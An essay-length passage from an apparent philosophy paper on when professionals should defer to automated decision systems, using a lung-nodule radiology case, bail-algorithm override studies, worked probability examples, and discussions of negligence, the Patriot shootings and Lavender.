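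Grundmann's own argument for this has two premises. The first is that a layperson who combines an expert's judgment with evidence the expert has already considered will end up with a somewhat different degree of belief from the expert's. The second is that the expert's response to that evidence is most likely the rational one, so the layperson's is most likely irrational. She may, for example, have counted the same evidence twice or weighed it badly. The argument applies only if she has no reason to think that she holds relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert is judging on grounds from outside the field, or that the same evidence allows more than one rational answer.

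These limits also give Grundmann a reply to Lackey. An expert's opinion replaces only reasons within the expert's field. If a prescription is physically impossible to follow, the patient can reject it without any medical knowledge, and if a physician tells him he isn't in pain, he can rely on what he feels. But he can't reject an expert's claim just because it seems absurd, since some absurd-sounding claims are true. Grundmann's example is a rope tied tightly around the equator. If the rope were 12 metres longer, it would lie about 1.9 metres above the ground all the way round, although most people expect a gap close to zero.

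This reply seems right as far as it goes, but it makes preemption much narrower than Zagzebski's version. *The Weaknesses of Weak Preemptionism* argues that some qualified versions cannot explain how a layperson could rationally keep disagreeing with an authority.

Another argument for preemption is that trusting an authority involves lowering one's guard, and therefore not using one's own reasons even as a backup. Jäger rejects this argument in *The Trust Argument for Preemptionism*. One reason to agree with him is that people can stop looking for further evidence without discarding the evidence they already have.

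### Deference in terms of probability

Deference can also be stated as a rule about probabilities. Let H be the hypothesis that the nodule is malignant, P(H) the radiologist's probability for it and S(H) the system's. She defers fully to the system if, for every value of x,

P(H | S(H) = x) = x.

In other words, if she learns that the system's probability is 5%, hers becomes 5%, and if she learns that it is 60%, hers becomes 60%. This describes someone who learns nothing else. Preemption requires more, because the radiologist has evidence of her own. If E is that evidence, preemption in its unrestricted form requires

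P(H | S(H) = x and E) = x.

Once she knows the system's figure, her own evidence makes no difference to her probability.

This can go wrong if she has evidence that the system lacks. Suppose that the program works from the image alone and that its figures are accurate, so that 5% of the nodules it scores at 5% are malignant. Of 1,000 patients with that score, 50 have cancer and 950 do not. If 60% of those with cancer are heavy smokers, compared with 20% of the others, there are 30 heavy smokers with cancer and 190 without. The probability of cancer for a heavy smoker with a score of 5% is then 30 in 220, or about 14%. A radiologist who keeps her estimate at 5% ignores what she knows about the patient's smoking. But she shouldn't ignore the score either, because the 14% is calculated from it.

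The answer changes if the program already uses the smoking history and uses it well. In that case, 5% of the heavy smokers with a score of 5% have cancer, and raising the figure to 14% would count the smoking twice. Raising the figure because of the spiky edges may also count them twice, even if the program sees only the image, because the edges are in the image.

A better rule for someone with evidence of her own is

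P(H | E and S(H | E) = x) = x,

where S(H | E) is the probability the system would give if it also had her evidence. She then defers to the system's way of weighing evidence, not to its actual output. In practice, she can seldom find out what that probability would be, so she has to estimate how much her evidence would change the score. A bare label makes this harder. "Benign" might mean a 1% chance of cancer or a 10% chance, depending on the threshold the designers chose.

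Written this way, preemption and the total-evidence view are closer than they first appear. Grundmann would let the radiologist use the smoking history if she has reason to think the program lacked it. On the total-evidence view, if she weighs all her evidence correctly, evidence the system has already weighed well won't change her probability. The two views still disagree about what her belief should rest on when she and the system agree, which is the case Jäger emphasises. They can also lead to different mistakes, because people don't weigh evidence perfectly. A radiologist who tries to weigh everything may count the smoking history twice, while one who lets the score replace all her other evidence may not count it at all.

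### Whether a machine can be an authority

Some philosophers doubt that a machine can be an epistemic authority. Some accounts require an authority to have beliefs and be able to communicate reasons for its judgments, which would seem to rule out many current systems. Others require only that it be better placed to provide reliable knowledge. Rico Hauswald and Lange both hold that some AI systems can qualify, and Lange calls them artificial epistemic authorities. He argues that some systems already outperform human experts in specific areas and detect patterns in large datasets that no person could, so the gap between system and user resembles the one between expert and layperson. He adds that such systems, like human experts, are often opaque to the people who rely on them. But this similarity is hardly a reason to grant them authority, since unreliable sources can be opaque too.

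Lange also finds it intuitively compelling that AI systems already serve as authorities, and takes this as a reason to reject accounts of authority that require beliefs. This is unlikely to convince anyone who doesn't share the intuition, and an opponent could describe the same systems as very good instruments.

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue in *Experts or Authorities?* that AI systems cannot be experts, however accurate their predictions, because they lack the intellectual abilities and the relation to understanding that expertise requires. In their view, if a person successfully makes a system part of her own way of working, the two form a hybrid agent that can be both an expert and an authority. Any duty to rely on superior judgment would then be a duty to rely on the hybrid, not on the software.

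How much the lack of understanding matters depends on what the authority is for. The track-record argument and the probability rules require only that the source be reliable enough. Understanding matters more if an authority should also help people see why something is true, as in Jäger's Socratic approach. It may also matter if, as Keren thinks, an authority passes on its own good reasons for a belief, since it is unclear whether a program has any. If Ferrario and colleagues are right that the authority is the radiologist and the system working together, the radiologist's behaviour is also self-defeating in a way, because she has stopped contributing her part.

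People can still *defer* to machines, because deference requires only that they treat the source as an authority. Jovchevski and colleagues define deference in terms of "another agent", and a program may not be an agent. But they report that operators tend to perceive automated systems as highly capable agents, which is enough for deference in their sense.

Lange thinks that even if some machines are authorities, preemption is riskier with them than with human experts. The most persuasive of Lange's three reasons is that a system's general success may lead users to assume that its output already reflects their reasons. This is often a fair assumption about a human colleague who has read the same file, but a program given only the image can't have taken the smoking history into account. A defender of limited preemption could reply that such users misapply the view, since it doesn't cover evidence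 the source lacks, but this reply is of little practical help if the mistake is common.

Lange's next reason is that misplaced trust is harder to notice with machines. People can question a human authority who hesitates or reasons incoherently, but he says AI systems show no hesitation or self-doubt. They can also shape what users see without users noticing. The claim about hesitation seems too general, because designers can make a system display its uncertainty, though this helps only if the displayed figure is accurate.

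His remaining reason is that users who defer to a system that gives only a result are left without grounds they understand, as when a doctor drops her own reasoning for an unexplained diagnosis. This is a strong point about systems that give only a label such as "benign". It applies less clearly to language models that offer explanations, but an explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing, as the dermatology study suggests.

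Lange concludes that users should treat a system's output as a contributory reason, added to their own reasons. But he also thinks they should defer by default and withhold deference only under certain conditions, such as when they have evidence the system probably did not use. In practice, this is close to Grundmann's limited preemption.

### The radiologist's reasoning

In the lung nodule case, the radiologist may or may not end up believing that the nodule is benign. If she does, she has deferred in what she believes. If she still thinks it is probably not benign, she has deferred only in what she does, like the clerk who applies a score he disbelieves, except that nobody has ordered her to.

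If she does change her mind, preemption describes her reasoning best. She reaches a conclusion from the spiky edges and the smoking history, then sets it aside because she considers the system a better authority. On the total-evidence view, she would instead weigh that evidence against the label and find it less convincing, but nothing in the case suggests that she does this.

But calling her a preemptionist doesn't justify her. Grundmann's argument concerns laypeople, and she is an experienced radiologist, so she would need much better evidence than a layperson would that the system can assess the scan better than she can. He accepts that weak evidence of expertise only partly undercuts a person's own reasons. His limits also allow her to use the smoking history if she has reason to think that the system received only the image. Preemption would support adopting the system's verdict if the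 system had received all her evidence and she had good reason to think that it assesses such evidence much better than she does. Even then, it wouldn't necessarily support sending the patient home without follow-up, because a small probability of cancer can justify another scan.

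## When deferring to a system is justified

The best defence of a radiologist who follows an automated system is that doing so is better for her patients. According to the track-record argument, if the system makes fewer mistakes than she does on the kind of scan she is reading, overriding it whenever she disagrees will introduce more errors than it corrects, and her patients will be worse off. The argument applies even if she is skilled and conscientious, since it assumes only that the system is more accurate. Whether she owes her patients anything besides accuracy is a separate question.

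Jovchevski and colleagues partly accept this, allowing that deference may be rational when a system reliably and significantly outperforms people at tasks that people can't verify, or could verify only by spending an unreasonable amount of time. Human intervention might then even be undesirable. In their view, deference is a problem when an operator has weighed contrary evidence and can judge from it that the cue is wrong. But the accuracy argument applies to operators even when they can check a cue, if they are less accurate than the system. If the radiologist's readings are wrong more often than the labels, her judgment that this label is wrong is itself one of those less reliable readings, so she needs some reason to think that this case is an exception.

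### Statistical prediction and the broken leg

Psychologists were arguing about when to defer to a formula long before hospitals used AI. In 1954, Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of forecasting what people will do. As Grove and Meehl describe them in a 1996 review, a formal method uses an equation, a graph or an actuarial table to arrive at a probability, while an informal method relies on a conclusion that a clinician reaches "in the head". Both can start from the same facts, such as a prisoner's age and previous convictions, and differ only in how they combine them.

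Bishop and Trout conclude from the research, in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, that statistical rules given the same evidence as human experts are at least as reliable on problems of social prediction, and typically more reliable. They call this the Golden Rule of Predictive Modeling, and they consider Grove and Meehl's exhaustive review of studies comparing the two methods the most definitive case for it. Experts don't always welcome such findings. One statistical rule predicted auction prices of mature red Bordeaux better than expert tasters did, accounting for 83% of the variance. Bishop and Trout quote a report that the wine trade's reaction was "somewhere between violent and hysterical".

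Meehl also gave the best-known reason for overriding a formula. Suppose a formula with a good record predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who learns that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Broken legs are too rare to have affected the formula, but this one will obviously affect whether he goes out. The exception is narrow. It applies only when the observer knows a specific fact that the formula leaves out and the effect of that fact is hardly in doubt, so a vague impression that the professor looks tired would not be enough.

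Gordon Allport, a psychologist whom Meehl quotes in the book, had a more sweeping objection. He called it a "fatal non-sequitur" to reason that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, then this delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending. If he were right, the radiologist could learn nothing about her patient from a system's record. But the objection would undermine her own reading too. She suspects cancer because spiky nodules in smokers have often been malignant, so she is also drawing a conclusion about one patient from what happened to others.

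### How overrides turn out

Researchers can test whether people can pick out the real exceptions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2025), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang examined what happens when bail judges override an algorithm. The data come from one US city between October 2016 and March 2020, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. The city's algorithm scored each defendant's risk of misconduct before trial and recommended whether to release them. Judges saw the score along with other reports and could override the recommendation.

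Such comparisons are difficult because nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have misbehaved if released, so the researchers developed statistical tools to account for this. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10% outperformed the algorithm in accuracy and fairness.

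The accuracy argument seems to hold for most of these judges, since they would have made fewer mistakes by following the algorithm more often. But a judge can have aims that a misconduct score doesn't measure. A judge who releases a defendant to keep him from losing his job may be deliberately accepting a higher risk, which isn't necessarily an error. The result also doesn't support abolishing discretion, because one judge in ten used it well.

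Call workers in a US child-welfare service, who had to decide which reports to pass on for investigation, did better with a risk tool that sometimes displayed the wrong score. When the tool had misestimated the risk, they appropriately overrode its recommendation in most cases, and they avoided errors of omission when the score was too low. This may be because a miscalculated score can plainly clash with what the caller has just described. Evidence like that would be closer to Meehl's broken leg than a judge's general impression of a defendant is.

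A better algorithm also can't improve decisions if people ignore it. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports that decision aids have had little or no effect on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The effect can still be larger in marginal cases. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright thinks the recommendations may have reduced judges' liability for mistakes. If so, a judge may follow a recommendation without considering it more accurate than her own judgment.

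The medical evidence is also mixed. Doctors working with language models have not always done better than the models alone, which suggests some of their overrides were mistaken. But the pathologists in Rosbach's experiment seem to have gained nothing overall by moving to the AI's side of the threshold.

### A worked example

In this example with invented figures, a system classifies lung nodules correctly 95% of the time and a radiologist 85% of the time, whether the nodule is benign or malignant. Half of all nodules are malignant. The errors are independent, so the radiologist is no more likely to err on scans the system gets wrong than on other scans.

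If s is the system's accuracy and r the radiologist's, the probability that the system is right when they disagree is

s(1 − r) / [s(1 − r) + r(1 − s)].

Out of 10,000 nodules, the system correctly classifies 1,425 that the radiologist gets wrong, and the radiologist correctly classifies 425 that the system gets wrong. The system is therefore right in 77% of their 1,850 disagreements. The table adds two variations, one where the radiologist is unusually good at this kind of nodule and one where the system is unusually bad at it, perhaps because its training data contained few examples.

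| System's accuracy | Radiologist's accuracy | Only the system is right | Only the radiologist is right | System right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85% | 1,425 | 425 | 77% |
| 95% | 97% | 285 | 485 | 37% |
| 70% | 85% | 1,050 | 2,550 | 29% |

An overall accuracy of 95% for the system is compatible with any of these rows. A radiologist who knows only the overall figures should expect the system to be right when it disagrees with her. If she has good reason to think one of the lower rows describes this nodule, she should expect to be right herself.

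Independence is probably the least realistic assumption, because a blurred image or an unusual tumour can mislead both the radiologist and the system. Suppose that both are wrong about 300 of the 10,000 nodules, instead of the 75 that independence implies, while the system's overall accuracy stays at 95% and the radiologist's at 85%. The radiologist is then wrong alone 1,200 times and the system only 200 times, so the system is right in 86% of disagreements. Shared errors therefore strengthen the case for following the more accurate of the two.

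The share of malignant nodules also matters. If only one in ten is malignant, a "benign" label that the radiologist disputes is correct about 97% of the time.

### Acting on an uncertain answer

If the system is right in 77% of disagreements, the radiologist should believe that a nodule it labels benign is probably benign. It doesn't follow that she should send the patient home. Suppose a needless follow-up causes one unit of harm and a missed cancer causes ten. Out of 100 patients whose nodules the system labels benign and she labels malignant, 77 have a harmless nodule and 23 have cancer. Discharging them all causes 230 units of harm, while following them all up causes 77. Follow-up is therefore the better policy, even though the system is probably right about each patient.

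With these stakes, follow-up is better whenever the chance of cancer is above one in eleven, or about 9%. If half of all nodules are malignant, the system would have to be right just over 98% of the time to justify discharging a patient against the judgment of a radiologist who is right 85% of the time. If only one nodule in ten is malignant, the chance of cancer after the same disagreement is about 3%, and discharging the patient is the better choice. The radiologist in the original case could therefore have been right to discharge her patient if the risk was low enough, though a heavy smoker's risk is unlikely to be that low.

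The stakes also affect which labels she can safely follow. If the system labels a nodule suspicious and she thinks it benign, the first row of the table implies a 77% chance of cancer, so she should order the follow-up. If the system labels it benign and she thinks it malignant, she should also order one. On these figures, when they disagree, she should defer to the system about what to do only if it labels the nodule suspicious.

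### Lange's conditions and the nodule

Lange proposes a rule for users of a system that has qualified as an authority. They should defer to it unless at least one of four conditions holds:

1. The question lies outside the domain in which the system has a validated record.
2. There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors in the system.
3. A comparably reliable authority, human or artificial, disagrees.
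4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

A user who finds that one of these conditions holds should withhold or reconsider deference, but that alone doesn't justify following their own opinion instead. If the user has new evidence, for example, Lange suggests either asking the system for an updated assessment or weighing their own reasoning against its conclusion.

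The system in the lung nodule case is designed to assess such nodules, so the question seems at first to fall within its domain. But if its validation included few spiky nodules, a good overall result is weak evidence that it is right about this one. The radiologist's belief that the label is wrong isn't evidence of recurring errors. She would have such evidence if she and her colleagues had seen the software label several spiky nodules benign that later proved malignant.

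The condition about a conflicting authority is harder to apply. For Lange, an authority must be in a substantially better position than the user, so the radiologist can't be an authority for herself, and an equally skilled colleague wouldn't strictly count either. This seems too strict, because agreement between ordinary experts can be strong evidence. In the invented example, if a second radiologist with 85% accuracy independently judges the nodule malignant too, the chance that the "benign" label is correct falls from 77% to 37%. The real effect would probably be smaller, since radiologists with similar training tend to make similar mistakes. Lange does cite Kempt and Nagel's argument for using second human opinions when an AI system and an expert disagree.

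The last condition covers the smoking history if the program worked from the image alone, but probably not the spiky edges, which are in the image. She can't apply the condition properly without knowing what information the program received.

Lange's rule concerns whether to believe something, so it doesn't take the stakes into account. Even if none of the conditions holds, a 23% chance of cancer can justify a follow-up.

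Lange also thinks few current systems would easily qualify as authorities. They would need sustained accuracy in their domain, continuous checks on their reliability, and a way for users to notice when they should withhold deference. Narrowly focused medical imaging systems can come close if they have been rigorously validated clinically and give clinicians a structured way to question odd results. The radiologist's system might be one of these, but she can't know that from the label alone.

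### Competence and values

Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, treats a computer's competence as an empirical matter, to be judged by its record and the justifications it offers. A record is usually enough where decisions are clearly right or wrong, as in betting on horses. Justifications matter more where the standards are fuzzy, as in grading essays. One of his examples, the program MYCIN, advised physicians on antibiotics and could explain its recommendations, 75% of which experts found acceptable in a preliminary evaluation. Moor thinks "the computer says so" should carry no weight unless someone has rigorously tested the computer's competence.

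Follow-up can often establish whether a nodule was malignant, so the radiologist can rely mainly on the system's record. In Moor's view, the lack of an explanation wouldn't make the system incompetent if it had a good record on such cases. But she would still need to know that record, and an explanation might help her work out whether this patient is an exception.

Moor rejects the maxim that computers should never make decisions people can't override. He imagines computers that drive so well that deaths and injuries fall substantially, and accidents rise sharply when people override them. He thinks this would be a persuasive moral argument for not letting people override them. The bail study gives this argument some support in a real setting, although removing the override there would also have prevented the better decisions that one judge in ten made.

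The decisions Moor would never leave to computers are what our basic goals and values should be and which of them take priority. He thinks this prohibition excludes very little, because people rarely decide to change their basic values. But professionals have to apply priorities all the time. Priorities partly determine how much worse a missed cancer is than a needless scan, and how much risk to the public justifies jailing someone who has not been convicted.

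A program that turns a probability of cancer into the label "benign" relies on a cutoff, usually one its designers chose. The radiologist can accept the program's estimate of the probability and still decide with the patient whether it is low enough to go without a follow-up. If she simply acts on the label, she also defers to the designers' priorities, perhaps without knowing what they were.

### The control problem

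Philosophers of technology use the term "control problem" for the tendency of people to become complacent or over-reliant when they supervise a reliable system. Some argue that, except in special circumstances, high-stakes decisions should use only tools that are significantly better than people at the task. The danger is greatest when a system usually works well but still makes serious mistakes, because operators stop looking for them. People tend to stay alert when a system often fails, and a nearly perfect system needs little supervision.

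This is a good reason not to count on human supervision to make a mediocre system safe. But a system can be much better than people without being nearly perfect. In the invented example, the system gets 500 of 10,000 nodules wrong, and the radiologist will catch none of those errors if she becomes complacent and follows every label. Without the system, though, she would make 1,500 errors, so waiting for a nearly perfect system would also harm patients. This comparison counts all errors equally, but a system that makes fewer errors overall could still miss more cancers.

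One alternative is to let a system decide only where its errors do little harm. In 2018, New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which runs a national injury scheme, planned to introduce software that could accept straightforward claims but not decline any. Staff would handle all other claims. A hospital could apply the same idea by letting software order follow-up scans but not discharge patients. This would prevent some missed cancers but lead to more needless scans.

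### Recognising an exception

Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that if a computer makes decisions because human judgment is inadequate, a human supervisor who must decide which of its decisions to accept "has been given an impossible task".

This is too pessimistic about exceptions that depend on the system's inputs or testing. The radiologist may be able to find out that the system never received the patient's smoking history, even if it reads scans better than she does. The hospital can also check which kinds of nodule the validation study included, if the developer discloses this.

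She is much less able to detect recurring errors by herself. Suppose she learns the outcome of six disagreements about spiky nodules in a year, and the system was right in four of them. Six cases are too few to tell whether it is right in 77% of such disagreements or only 37%. She also learns more from some decisions than from others. If she orders a follow-up, she will often find out whether the label was correct, but if she discharges the patient, a missed cancer may come to light years later at another hospital. Judges face a similar problem because nobody finds out what detained defendants would have done if released.

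Hospitals and courts can record each case in which an operator disagrees with the system, along with the operator's reason and the eventual outcome. With enough cases, they could find out which operators and which kinds of reasons improve on the system's decisions. Individual operators can't safely assume that they belong to the minority who override well, since only one judge in ten did in the bail study.

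Without such records, an operator has better grounds for overriding a system when she can point to a specific, important fact it did not use than when she just feels it is wrong. If one kind of mistake is far worse than the other, she can also take the cautious option even while accepting that the system is probably right.

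## How deference differs from negligence

Two operators who follow the same wrong cue can be at fault for different reasons, or only one may be at fault. Jovchevski and colleagues associate weak automation bias with negligence, because an operator who doesn't consult accessible evidence exposes others to a risk she should have known about. They regard strong automation bias as a different fault, because an operator who defers has the evidence but discounts it. On this view, the colleague who never opens the lung scan is careless, while the radiologist takes care but wrongly gives up her own judgment.

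### Negligence and related faults

Negligence is a failure to take the care that a situation and a role demand. *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* (Coco, 2023) gives two legal definitions. In English criminal law, people are negligent if they fall below the standard of a reasonable person by taking an unjustifiable risk, whether or not they are aware of it. Under the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, people are negligent if they fail to perceive a substantial and unjustifiable risk that they should have perceived, and the failure is a gross departure from reasonable care. The radiologist who saw the danger but deferred anyway could therefore be negligent under the English definition but not under the American one.

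Reckless people, by contrast, know about the risk. Coco quotes a Red Cross commentary that describes recklessness as the attitude of someone who is not certain of a result but "accepts the possibility of it happening".

Suppose that several doctors discharge the patient with the lung nodule. One signs without opening the scan because it doesn't occur to her that the label might be wrong, which is negligent. Another thinks the nodule could well be cancer but wants to go home, which is reckless. A third studies the scan and reasonably but wrongly concludes that the nodule is harmless, which is an honest error. A trainee studies it just as carefully but lacks the competence to know what spiky edges mean, although she may have been negligent in accepting the work, or the hospital in assigning it to her.

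### Blame for what people fail to notice

The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued in 1997 that people rarely deserve blame for overlooking a risk they weren't thinking about. He holds that a doctor who doesn't know she is doing wrong is to blame only if she is to blame for not knowing. She can't decide to know something, so any blame for her ignorance must come from an earlier act or omission, such as skipping a check. But she may not have realised that skipping the check was wrong either, and then the same question arises about that choice. So she is to blame only if the chain leads back to an act or omission she knew was wrong at the time. Gideon Rosen defends a similar argument and adds that it is very hard to tell whether people acted against their better judgment, so nobody should be confident that a particular person is to blame.

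George Sher rejects this conclusion in his 2009 book *Who Knew?*. He compares the view he opposes to a searchlight, because on that view people are responsible only for what their conscious attention lights up. In one of his cases, a mother leaves the family dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school, is distracted by a problem there and forgets the dog. Most people would hold her responsible, although she never chose to neglect the dog. Sher's explanation is roughly that people can be responsible for overlooking something if their evidence should have alerted them to it and their own attitudes and dispositions explain why it didn't.

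Zimmerman's argument has the awkward consequence that a doctor too indifferent to think of opening the scan may escape blame, while one who thinks of it, knows she should, and doesn't bother can be to blame. Sher avoids this result but has more trouble with tiredness. When a conscientious doctor forgets something at the end of a night shift, the lapse also comes from the way her mind works, but it is not clear that it reflects badly on her.

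The dispute also matters for the radiologist who defers. She noticed everything relevant about the patient, but if she sincerely believed that following the system was best for him, she didn't think she was doing wrong. Zimmerman and Rosen would have to excuse her unless she was to blame for trusting the system so much. She probably didn't know how reliable the system is on nodules like this one. So the contrast between an operator who lacks evidence and one who has it is too simple, because she had the first-order evidence, about the patient, but may have been negligent about the second-order evidence, about the system.

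### Blame, excuses and remedies

It is hard to say which of the two doctors deserves more blame. The radiologist examined the patient's scan and took his smoking seriously, whereas the colleague gave him no attention. But the radiologist had a specific warning and could easily have ordered a follow-up, while the colleague knew only that software sometimes makes mistakes.

Their excuses also differ. The colleague has a good excuse if she couldn't reasonably have checked, perhaps because the image wouldn't load or because she had far too many scans to read. The radiologist can't use that excuse, because she did check. Her best excuse would be that someone misinformed her. For example, the hospital might have told its staff that the system outperformed specialists on spiky nodules, when the developer had tested it on very few. This would partly excuse the colleague too, since it would make checking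 seem less necessary.

Failing to check is not always negligent. Suppose that one "benign" label in 1,000 is wrong and that a radiologist who checks would catch half of those errors. She would have to check 2,000 scans to find one cancer the system missed. At five minutes a scan, that is about 167 hours of work, time that might be better spent on other patients. If one label in 20 were wrong, she would find a missed cancer every 40 scans, or every three hours and twenty minutes, and skipping the check would be much harder to defend. A doctor who reasonably leaves certain scans to a very reliable system will occasionally follow a wrong label even though contrary evidence was available. Weak automation bias should therefore count as negligence only if a careful person in the same position would have checked.

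A rule that doctors must open every scan before signing would change the behavior of a doctor who signs without looking, but it wouldn't help a radiologist who already opens every scan and always defers to the system. Her patients fare the same as if she never looked. She needs to know what information the system received and how well it does on similar cases.

Requiring people to justify their decisions might reduce carelessness. Cummings describes a flight-simulation experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which participants who had to justify their strategies made fewer errors of omission and commission. Coco finds the result appealing but notes that it is disputed. Requiring justification may help less with deference, since an operator who defers can cite the system's record.

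### When trust explains the failure to check

One objection to separating deference from negligence is that people may fail to check *because* they defer. Coco treats both automation bias and complacency as manifestations of overtrust. The colleague may leave the scan unopened because she thinks the system reads scans better than she does. She hasn't formed a judgment about this nodule, but she has in effect ranked the system's judgment above any she might have formed. She seems to defer as much as the radiologist does, only earlier.

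This objection seems right, because whether an operator looked at the evidence is a separate question from why she followed the cue. A doctor may skip the scan because she wants to go home, without any view about the system. Another may see the spiky edges on the scan, remain convinced that she knows better than the software, and sign off on its result anyway to avoid an argument with her manager. Neither defers epistemically, although the first shows weak bias and the second follows a wrong cue with the evidence in front of her.

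Jovchevski and colleagues partly accept the overlap, saying that their argument about the duty to exercise human judgment also applies to some extent to weak bias. But if deference is a problem because operators surrender their judgment, the colleague who trusts the system too much to look has surrendered at least as much as the radiologist, so a single decision can be both negligent and deferential.

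### Whether deferring is just recklessness

Another objection is that existing categories of fault already cover the radiologist. If she still thinks the nodule is probably malignant when she signs, she knowingly exposes the patient to a serious risk, which is reckless unless something justifies it. If the label has convinced her that the risk is tiny, she isn't reckless, because she is no longer aware of a substantial risk. She may still be negligent if a reasonable radiologist who knew as little about the system would not have let it convince her.

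A person is reckless only if the risk she knowingly takes is unjustifiable. In the earlier worked example, discharging the patient was the worse choice when the chance of cancer was 23% but the better one when it was about 3%. A radiologist who knowingly accepts the 3% risk after weighing it properly is not reckless, even if her patient turns out to have cancer.

Civil law can reach similar answers without any concept of deference. In English law, a doctor normally meets the standard of care if she follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts, provided the practice withstands logical scrutiny. By this test, a radiologist who follows the software's label is not negligent if responsible radiologists would do the same in such a case, even if the patient is harmed. If none would, she has breached the standard, and her trust in the software does not excuse her.

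Jovchevski and colleagues could reply that recklessness and negligence describe how an operator handled a risk, while deference describes how she came to take it. This is a real difference. A typical reckless person puts their own convenience ahead of someone else's safety, whereas the radiologist thinks she is protecting her patient. That may be a reason to blame her less, and it affects which remedy would work, but it doesn't make deference a separate wrong. To show that it is, they need their further claims that deference compromises the operator's autonomy and breaches a duty to judge, even when the risk to the patient is acceptable.

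### The Patriot shootings

The official findings give little support to the claim by Jovchevski and colleagues that the Patriot crews in Iraq knew the system was unreliable and followed it anyway. If the crews did know, the shootings might be examples of strong bias.

According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, flying directly at the battery. The battery crew had about a minute to decide, not the ten seconds Cummings gives for the Patriot operators. They launched the Patriot missile themselves, so they did more than fail to veto the computer's decision.

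The crew also checked by sending the aircraft an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) query, to which a friendly aircraft should reply automatically, and got no answer. The board of inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault its aircrew didn't know about. A second type of IFF code might have identified the aircraft, but the battery had not loaded that code. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace. As far as they could tell, the evidence supported the classification. On these findings, the crew consulted the evidence they could access and did not set it aside.

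The crew could have waited, and the British board thought that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the missile had been real, waiting could have killed them, and the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence by the crew and charged or disciplined nobody. Central Command was investigating its own side, but the British board also found that the crew had complied with the rules of engagement. The board criticised those rules, the training and the very broad criteria that the computer used to recognise missiles.

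The loss of the American F/A-18 eleven days later is less clear. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, and each report made the operators "increasingly confident" in the others. The command centre then ordered the launch. Agreement between two batteries is strong evidence only if they are unlikely to make the same mistake, and two Patriot radars tracking the same jet may well make the same one. NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, an online copy of a news story, quotes a finding that soldiers violated the procedures for preparing the launch. That could have been negligent, but the public summary didn't specify which procedures they broke or whether following them would have saved the pilot. Central Command decided that no disciplinary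 action was warranted.

Some evidence suggests that people in the field knew about false alarms. A press report in the AI Incident Database describes operators seeing missiles that didn't exist and friendly aircraft labelled as missiles. It also describes a representative of Raytheon, the manufacturer, running into one command post and shouting at the operators not to shoot. The report doesn't establish what the crews who fired had seen.

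Senior officers and planners had a stronger reason for doubt. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles during a month in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. As a rough illustration, if Patriot batteries had misidentified one sortie in a thousand, they would have raised 41 false alarms and nine real ones, making about four in five alarms false. The board concluded that operating the system largely automatically suited heavy missile attacks but not skies full of friendly aircraft, and it called for more operator control.

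Other accounts also trace the shootings to decisions that others made long before the crews fired. *Machine Failing* (2024) attributes the shootings largely to software choices by procurement officials and contractors, without denying that human error played a part. John Hawley, an army psychologist quoted in Breaking Defense (2017), wrote that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". If the crews' approval added so little, any negligence probably lay mainly with the people who designed the systems, trained the crews and deployed both.

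Training crews to distrust the equipment would also be dangerous. Coco cites an account in which distrust of a correct computer assessment contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Cummings emphasises a poor display that didn't show how fast the airliner was changing altitude, so the crew had to work it out during combat.

### Lavender

In 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender in Gaza to produce lists of people as potential targets. Jovchevski and colleagues cite his report for the claim that human analysts often approved these targets with minimal scrutiny, sometimes within a few seconds. The Israeli military disputed the reporting, saying that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and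 that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

Jovchevski and colleagues disagree with writers who treat Lavender as an example of automation bias. If the analysts had no reasonable chance to verify a target, or to act on what they found, the evidence was not accessible to them. Jovchevski and colleagues conclude that the resulting deaths are examples of "wrongful use or malicious misuse" of a decision-support system.

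This is right but incomplete, because fault also depends on who decided that a few seconds were enough. If analysts had time to examine each target, as the military's account implies, and approved names without doing so, they were at least negligent. They were reckless if they realised that some of the names were probably wrong. If commanders set a pace that ruled out checking, most of the fault is theirs. Even then, they may have been reckless about errors rather than malicious.

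An analyst who couldn't check the names is not automatically blameless. If he knew that he couldn't verify them and that approving them could kill people, he knowingly took part in a dangerous practice. Whether he could reasonably have refused is a further question. Even if the case falls outside the definition of automation bias, that doesn't settle who was responsible for what.

### Criminal responsibility for mistaken attacks

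Coco imagines a drone that mistakes a civilian car for an enemy military vehicle and an operator who approves its request to fire. To convict the operator at the International Criminal Court (ICC) of intentionally attacking civilians, a prosecutor would have to prove that the operator knew the people in the car were civilians and intended to attack them. If he believed the drone, he lacked that knowledge. His mistake doesn't have to be reasonable, although a very unreasonable one may suggest that he is lying about what he believed.

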